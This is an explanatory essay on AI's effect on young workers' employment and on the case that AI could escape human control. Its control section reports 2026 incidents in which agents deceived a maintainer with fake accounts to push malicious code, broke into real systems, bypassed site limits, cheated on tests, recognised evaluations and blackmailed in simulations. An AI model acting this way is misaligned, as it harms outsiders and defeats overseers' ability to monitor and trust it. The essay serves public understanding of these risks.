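Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adjusting for them statistically. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in a sample of companies that goes back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed | Likely range |
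|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept growing long after rates peaked. Working from home explains a little. The tax change is also a poor explanation, because the gap remains when the economists leave out technology companies and computer occupations, and because it widened from 15% in July 2025, when Congress reversed the change, to 19% a year later. The economists also considered outsourcing and found broadly the same pattern.

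Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, halving it and leaving a range that includes zero. Employers may have become less willing to hire young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted estimate overstates AI's effect. But AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, much as adjusting for tar in the lungs would hide some of the harm from smoking. The payroll data aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

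Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists who work for Google, argue that the case for blaming AI is flawed. They and others found that employment in more and less exposed jobs was already diverging before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that trends differed earlier, particularly around the pandemic. But they reply that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs were back at about their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so the later fall took them below it. This answers the claim that the fall only reversed a pandemic boom, but it doesn't rule out a slower change that was already under way. Google sells AI and would benefit if people worried less about jobs, but anyone with employment records from before 2022 can check when the divergence began.

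The older workers in the study are an imperfect comparison group because a hiring slump with any cause would hurt young people most. When companies stop hiring, a 45-year-old accountant keeps her job, while a 22-year-old struggles to find a first one. But the Stanford economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, which makes it harder to blame the whole pattern on graduates entering the job market in a bad year.

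The ADP sample also overrepresents large companies and occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Estimates adjusted for each company's overall hiring show a gap in the same direction, but they now depend more on how they are calculated. The researchers call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. AI probably explains some of the gap, but the share could be small.

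### Studies inside companies and in other countries

AI World reports that Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum studied résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters while senior employment kept growing. Adopting AI may not have caused the slowdown, because a company that was already planning to run with fewer juniors might also be quicker to advertise for an AI specialist.

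France has a similar pattern. In October 2026 Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Dismissing permanent staff is costly in France, so employers there would be expected to cut hiring first. American employers also mostly adjusted by hiring less, even though they can dismiss people far more easily.

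In Canada, the evidence against AI as the main cause is stronger. Statistics Canada found little evidence in November that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could affect the job.

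Teenagers account for much of Canada's youth unemployment problem. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that unemployment among 15-to-19-year-olds exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Many people that age work in shops and restaurants, where chatbots do little of the work. Overall youth unemployment fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026), while AI was improving fast.

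AI could still be affecting some Canadian jobs. The Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk had risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI because unemployed people took longer to find work in them, not because more people were losing or leaving jobs. Part of that period came before ChatGPT was released. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites Statistics Canada's finding that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, but it also reports a large fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding.

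In October 2025, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, calculated what share of all American workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs that existed when ChatGPT came out. For example, if clerks fell from 10% to 8% of the workforce and nurses rose from 10% to 12%, the share would be 2%. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it did when the internet spread in the late 1990s, and it had started to shift before ChatGPT came out.

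Yale's and Stanford's results are compatible. If an employer hires one fewer 23-year-old accountant and one more 40-year-old, the mix of occupations stays the same. Yale's measure would detect AI replacing accountants in general, but not employers hiring experienced accountants instead of beginners.

### What employers say about layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of layoffs blamed on AI. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to about 21%.

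Total cuts fell by 41% over the same period, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government agencies, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025, account for more than half of the decrease. The fall is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, but by this count layoffs are clearly not surging across the economy.

The count is also small compared with ordinary turnover, equal to about half of one percent of the 29 million jobs that Briggs estimates American employers eliminate each year. Challenger counts only announced cuts, so it would miss a small firm that quietly replaced its bookkeeper with software. It also excludes unfilled vacancies. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll data suggest, the count could miss most of the effect even if every employer told the truth.

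A single large announcement can greatly change the monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. In November Procter & Gamble said it would reduce the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Challenger recorded 16,807 cuts that month in consumer products and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. This company's four-year plan, rather than a sudden improvement in AI's ability to replace workers, probably explains much of the jump. Many of those jobs still exist, and "automation" in a factory may mean robots and conveyor belts more than language models.

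An employer's stated reason for layoffs doesn't prove what caused them. Executives have an incentive to blame AI because investors may respond better to efficiency gains than to weak sales. Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes is called AI washing. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because doing so would anger customers and staff. A company might also cut staff to pay for AI chips, in which case AI would have contributed to the layoffs without doing any of the workers' jobs.

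New York provides some evidence of AI washing. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers to say on their notice of a large layoff whether automation was a cause. In the first few months no employer ticked the box, although companies elsewhere were publicly crediting AI for cuts. Employers may have been more careful on an official form than in a speech to investors, but they may also have left the box blank to avoid bad publicity.

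Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) offers a useful test from Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast: an employer's plan should name the work AI will change. A plan would pass if it said "Software now answers 60% of our billing calls, so we need 200 fewer agents", but not if it said only "We are restructuring for the age of AI". With the first statement, an outsider could later check whether the company had hired 200 agents under another title.

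Nobody knows what share of the 142,393 cuts are AI washing, so the figure can't be used to measure how many jobs AI has displaced. But it helps explain why people are afraid. When an executive blames AI for cuts that have another cause, the company spreads alarm about jobs to make itself look good. This is hype, just as an exaggerated product demonstration is, and workers who hear it may fear for their own jobs.

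### Cutting hiring because of what AI might do

Employers could also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, even if it can't yet. New employees often cost more than they produce at first. Suppose a trainee costs a company $20,000 more than she produces in her first year, then produces $15,000 more than she costs each year after that. The company recovers its loss early in her third year. A manager who expects AI to take over the work after two years would expect to lose $5,000 by hiring her, so he doesn't.

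If companies were hiring less because they expected AI to take over some work, young people would be hit hardest and hiring would fall without layoffs, which is what happened in the payroll data. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that junior hiring slowed at companies adopting AI in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That timing also fits, because few companies could have reorganised their work around AI so quickly. However, interest rates were also rising, which could explain some of the slowdown.

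Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. A firm that expects to need fewer people has a reason to start leaving posts empty now, but the survey doesn't show how many firms had done so.

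Students who read that AI will replace programmers may also study something else, leaving fewer young applicants for programming jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. If the only cause were employers hiring less, pay would normally come under downward pressure, so fewer applicants could be part of the explanation. But employers seldom cut base pay, which would produce the same result without any change in what students study.

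Expectations of AI job loss can be self-fulfilling, but only to a limited extent. A manager who stops hiring because he is confident in AI is acting on optimism about the technology, which AI salesmen encourage more than campaigners against AI do. If he is wrong, work will pile up and he will have to hire again, or a competitor will hire the people he turned away. Expectations could explain several years of weak entry-level hiring, but they are unlikely to keep millions of people unemployed for long unless AI eventually does the work.

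### More code without as much more software

Programming is a good place to check whether higher output leads to job losses, because programmers took up AI early and their output is recorded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not increase.

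One company told its developers to double their number of changes. It could have kept half of them if it had wanted only as much code as before, but it wanted twice as much and could use them all. One company's choice doesn't show what others would choose. Developers given such a target may also split their work into smaller pieces, which raises the number of changes without producing more code.

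Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper estimate, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

The likely bottlenecks are deciding what to build, checking the code, making it work with everything else and persuading people to use it. An employer that dismissed two-thirds of its developers after coding activity nearly tripled would probably finish less software, because many of those developers also did this other work.

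Experienced developers are better protected from AI job loss than beginners. Companies used to give juniors the simple coding tasks that AI now does quickly, and a junior may not yet know enough to check AI's work. The two studies are therefore compatible with fewer openings for new programmers, though neither gives a reason to expect companies to cut programming jobs overall.

### What the data support on each claim

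There is good evidence that some entrants are worse off. In the American payroll data, young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind their peers, and France has a similar pattern in hiring. AI is probably part of the reason, though this is not proven. The 19% figure is the size of the whole gap, and AI's effect could be less than half as large. A 22-year-old who wants to work in customer service or programming has reasonable grounds for worry, regardless of anyone's campaign.

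The data contradict the claim that AI is causing mass unemployment now. Unemployment is at 4%, and employment in even the occupations most exposed to AI had grown by June 2026. The layoff counts don't prove a jobs crisis, because they rely on employers' explanations and cover a tiny share of the jobs that end each year.

The data are of little help in predicting whether AI will cause mass unemployment later. They show that AI did not displace workers on a large scale between 2022 and mid-2026, when it was less capable than it is now and most workplaces did not use it regularly. That is some evidence that employers adopt new technology slowly, but not evidence about what they would do with AI that could reliably complete a whole job. The Stanford data end in June, before the newest models came out, and a company may take a year or more to reorganise work around a new tool.

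Several measurements could change these conclusions within a few years:

| What to watch | Evidence of growing displacement | Evidence of a small effect or another cause |
|---|---|---|
| The gap among workers aged 22–25, which Stanford plans to update every month | It widens and spreads to people in their thirties and forties | It closes while employers use AI more |
| Hiring of young graduates in occupations with little exposure | It recovers while hiring in exposed ones stays low | It stays as weak as in exposed occupations |
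| Rates of losing jobs in exposed occupations | They rise above those in other occupations | They stay level with those in other occupations |
| Output in exposed industries | It rises while the number of workers falls | It falls along with the number of workers |
| The share of people aged 25–54 with a job | It falls without a recession | It stays steady |

The data already show faint signs of the first change. In the Stanford study's larger sample, which begins in 2021, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 7 points relative to the least exposed. In the sample that begins in 2018, the relative fall was 5 points and could have been due to chance. Neither sample shows a clear gap for workers in their late thirties or older.

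A recession would make employment figures harder to interpret, because unemployment would rise whether or not AI was taking jobs. If employers tend to automate during recessions, as Briggs found, the best evidence would come in the recovery, when they need more output and must choose between rehiring and using AI.

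## The case that AI could escape human control

The argument that people could lose control of AI is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, though since the summer of 2026 its supporters can also point to incidents involving real ones. It has five steps:

1. Developers are building AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work and act on their own.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the aims their developers intend.
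3. Many possible aims would give a system a reason to resist correction.
4. Competition makes developers less careful.
5. People could therefore lose control of a system too capable to stop, with catastrophic results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. But a person could accept all five statements and still think the danger is small, because "could" can mean anything from a remote chance to near certainty.

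### Systems that act on their own

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape control but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working unaided. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models can finish increasingly long software tasks.

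The linguist Emily Bender denies that language models understand anything. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across a stick.

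Today's models give sensible answers to questions like the islander's, and they also operate computers. Bender could still be right that they understand nothing, but that would matter little here because the argument depends on what a system does. A system can cause harm without understanding anything, as when a faulty thermostat lets the pipes freeze.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, doubts that AI will soon improve itself. He points out that no system had sustained its own improvement in the 60 years since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. He adds that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that performance rose smoothly with the amount of computing they paid for.

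El Louadi's evidence ends in November 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that, less than a year later, the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for letting Claude "lead" 26% of its AI development tasks, and Dario Amodei called this ordinary business. Leading a quarter of the tasks is still far from redesigning itself without people, so part of El Louadi's objection still holds.

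### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train an AI model by starting with billions of random numbers, having the model attempt a vast number of examples and tasks, and adjusting the numbers so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write the model's aims into it as a programmer writes rules. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as growing AI rather than building it. Nobody can yet tell from the final numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation.

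They compare training with evolution. Our ancestors survived partly because they liked energy-rich food, but we have since invented sweeteners that satisfy the same taste with almost no energy. The taste led people to what their bodies needed when they had only natural foods, but it no longer does.

The comparison leaves out that developers can test a model, find a bad tendency and retrain the model, which evolution could not do. Evan Hubinger, who leads this work at Anthropic, thought in November 2025 that most language models were "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he wrote that he would find it hard to choose between the considered values of one older Claude model and those of an average person. El Louadi adds that standard techniques reduced the worst failures year after year.

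Hubinger still worried about later models. One reason to worry is that testing works badly on a model that can recognise a test. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an open-source agent in a sealed environment. The agent worked out AISI's name and identified one of its staff. A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluator will pass the evaluation, and its developers won't know to retrain it.

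### Reasons to resist correction

The idea of instrumental convergence, that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, rests partly on a counting argument. Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for idealised decision-makers in many settings, keeping options open serves most possible goals.

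But training doesn't produce random aims, and Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained models. Developers also try to train models to accept correction.

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed that a machine could have a reason to accept human control if it serves its owner's interests but allows that it may have misunderstood them. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking her is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If the machine asks first, and she always judges correctly, she blocks the bad action and the average rises to 6.

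That result depends on how uncertain the machine is and how reliable her judgement is. If the machine puts the chance that the action is good at 95%, and she judges wrongly one time in five, acting at once is worth 8.5 on average and asking her first is worth 7.4. An overconfident machine could therefore resist correction while trying to help.

Most of the direct evidence that AI models resist human control comes from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. They have since added cases in which agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. Researchers designed these scenarios to put the models under pressure, and a model trained on novels about treacherous machines may be continuing a familiar story.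 If so, the behaviour should be rarer in ordinary use, but it would do just as much damage when it happened.

### Competition and caution

AI company employees have said that no developer can safely slow down alone, and Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned. Mowshowitz lists a further loosening of Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's third version drops the commitment to slow or stop on its own if the company can't give enough assurance that its models are safe. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a careful company has to be at the frontier to raise the standards of the others, which he calls a "race to the top". This would require the company to keep up with careless competitors.

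In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that competition can also reward caution, as it has with self-driving cars. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise's owner stopped funding the robotaxis, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

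Car companies learn this way because car accidents are visible and happen one at a time. AI developers had some visible accidents in 2026, and several restricted their work as a result. But developers can't learn this way if the first very serious AI accident is too big to recover from.

### From an escaped system to a catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a contest with superintelligence to a game against a chess program. An amateur can predict that she will lose even though she can't predict the program's moves. In their account, a machine that had a use for the energy and materials people depend on would be dangerous even if it didn't hate anyone.

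Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence is different from power. A chess program wins because the rules let it move pieces. Similarly, an AI system without passwords, money or permission to run code can do little, however intelligent it is. They recommend controls that engineers already use, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and keeping backups that don't depend on it. Many critics similarly argue that people will have plenty of chances to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument".

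These answers hold if people use the controls. In 2026, specialists at AISI deliberately gave highly capable models access to the open internet, and one of Anthropic's evaluation partners did so by mistake. Both groups knew far more about the danger than the average company that will use such models.

AI also faces a physical obstacle to causing human extinction. It runs in data centres that people supply with electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working unless robots could do those jobs. A system might wait until such robots existed, but that would give people more time to notice it. A lesser disaster, such as the collapse of a country's banking system, would not require robots.

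### What AI agents did in 2026

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the data to an exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

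In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

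Mythos 5 behaved this way in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs combined, but a rate of several per cent could have gone unnoticed in so few runs.

AISI had made the behaviour easier by deliberately leaving internet access on and switching off the filters that normally block hacking. It also had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

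One defence of Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task works from a running summary of what it has done. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

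After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models they tested also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

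Järviniemi and colleagues think the explanation may be "motivated reasoning", in which a model's written reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was a machine because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Such reasoning can also mislead safety monitors. After analysing an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic noted that its monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning would have justified it.

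This is strong evidence that training can fail to make a model respect limits, even when the model can state them correctly. It is much weaker evidence that AI resists correction, because the agents were trying to finish the exercise AISI had set them. None tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic's newest model in the study, Opus 5.5, did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. One explanation is better training. Another is that newer models more often recognise a test, which would make their good behaviour weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too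 often for the results to mean much. In a different set of simulations, it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Claude also committed four break-ins during Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives new details of these break-ins, which the company later disclosed to investors. Anthropic's evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In most of those transcripts, Claude had no internet access and no reason to hack anything, so one break-in per 120 million transcripts is not a measure of how often it breaks in when it has the chance.

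Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told Congress these cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that statement. The configuration error explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases from the company's evaluations and everyday internal work. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which the site marked as spam. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits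 During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

| Incident | Who investigated it | Conditions | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against outsiders, July | AISI, and Anthropic separately | Hacking test with internet access on and filters off | None found |
| Claude models broke into real systems, four cases | Anthropic | Hacking tests connected to the internet by mistake | Unauthorised access, including to one person's private information |
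| Claude got round limits on real websites, reported in October | Anthropic | Evaluations and internal work | "Minimal", by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR | Agents running inside OpenAI | A cyberattack on another company |

The Hugging Face attack fits the fear of losing control best. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents inside OpenAI began getting loose in May, before the attack, and groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources. The post marks the first anniversary of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who have an interest in defending its argument, and it describes events in terms of AI "civilizations". But it also cites METR's investigation,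 which it says showed in August that the situation was much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied.

Smaller breaches of the rules are common. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios:

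| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tests were simulated, so the cheating harmed nobody. Gray Swan sells AI security and gains when customers worry, but its rankings could embarrass developers who might buy from it. The differences in cheating rates between models suggest that developers can reduce cheating substantially, which is evidence against the idea that training always fails. Even so, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day with the best model would see about 80 cases of cheating daily.

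### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low in its August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

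METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples the company had kept out of the public version.

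The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or censor what they wrote. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the automation of AI research had been low in July. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. On METR's account, the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and Anthropic needs safeguards in place before the models improve past those limits.

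METR's findings are hard to reconcile with either the claim that AI companies' models were about to destroy humanity in the summer of 2026 or the claim that the fear is invented. METR, an independent and rather critical reviewer, thought the risk was low but found that Anthropic could not rule out misalignment.

Better tests might settle more of this, but few exist. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Companies report scores on alignment tests, she writes, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. She wants companies and investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

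### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, conducted in October 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that has received money from Open Philanthropy, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

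The researchers gave separate groups three versions of the question. The first group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for the second group, whose question added "within the next 100 years". The third group estimated the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

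Those answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording also affected forecasts of progress. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

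Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part. If 40% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more, the share among everyone invited could range from 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed with them, to 91%, if all did. The true share is probably far from both extremes, because the researchers revealed little about the survey's subject beforehand to avoid drawing a disproportionate number of worried people. Still, the respondents can't be assumed to represent the whole field.

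A later and much smaller survey helps explain why experts differ. Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who worried least tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among experts. The two groups debated for months but barely changed their estimates. Superforecasters also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, but it reached that standard in 2025, so even people with a good forecasting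 record can underestimate AI progress.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar loss of power | Next 100 years |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | Next 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction | Next ten years |

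Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates are both well above the middle of the range, and Hubinger's is more alarming than it looks because it covers only ten years. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year. Hinton has said that he would instinctively put the risk above 50%, but that he lowers the figure because other people he respects are less worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the risk is negligible.

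These percentages are judgements that can't be checked against past results. A weather forecaster can look back over hundreds of days given a 10% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody can do that with human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. Karger's team found that the answers also depended heavily on the format of the question. The typical answer from members of the public was a few per cent when they were asked for a percentage, but below one in a million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very rare events.

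A probability can still show where someone's reasoning leads. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided a version of the argument for loss of control into six steps. He gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and acts | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
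| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate above 10%. Small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot. 90% for every step would give 53%, while 50% would give less than 2%.

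The incidents of 2026 are most relevant to Carlsmith's third step, the difficulty of building safe systems. A reader who doubled the probability of that step to 80% because of them would raise the total to about 10%, and a reader who became certain of it would raise the total to about 13%. To think extinction likely, the reader would also need to be highly confident that AI systems will seek power on a vast scale and that people will fail to stop them. So far people have stopped every system that got loose, but none of those systems was close to superintelligent.

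## How to tell an honest warning from hype

Most people can't test an AI model themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who can. Many of those people work for AI companies, invest in them or campaign against them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not directly help or harm the speaker, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A driver believes a passenger who shouts that a lorry is coming, because the passenger would be in the same crash. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk generally conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge. An executive who warns of extinction is partly like the passenger, since he would die too, but he also benefits if the warning attracts investors.

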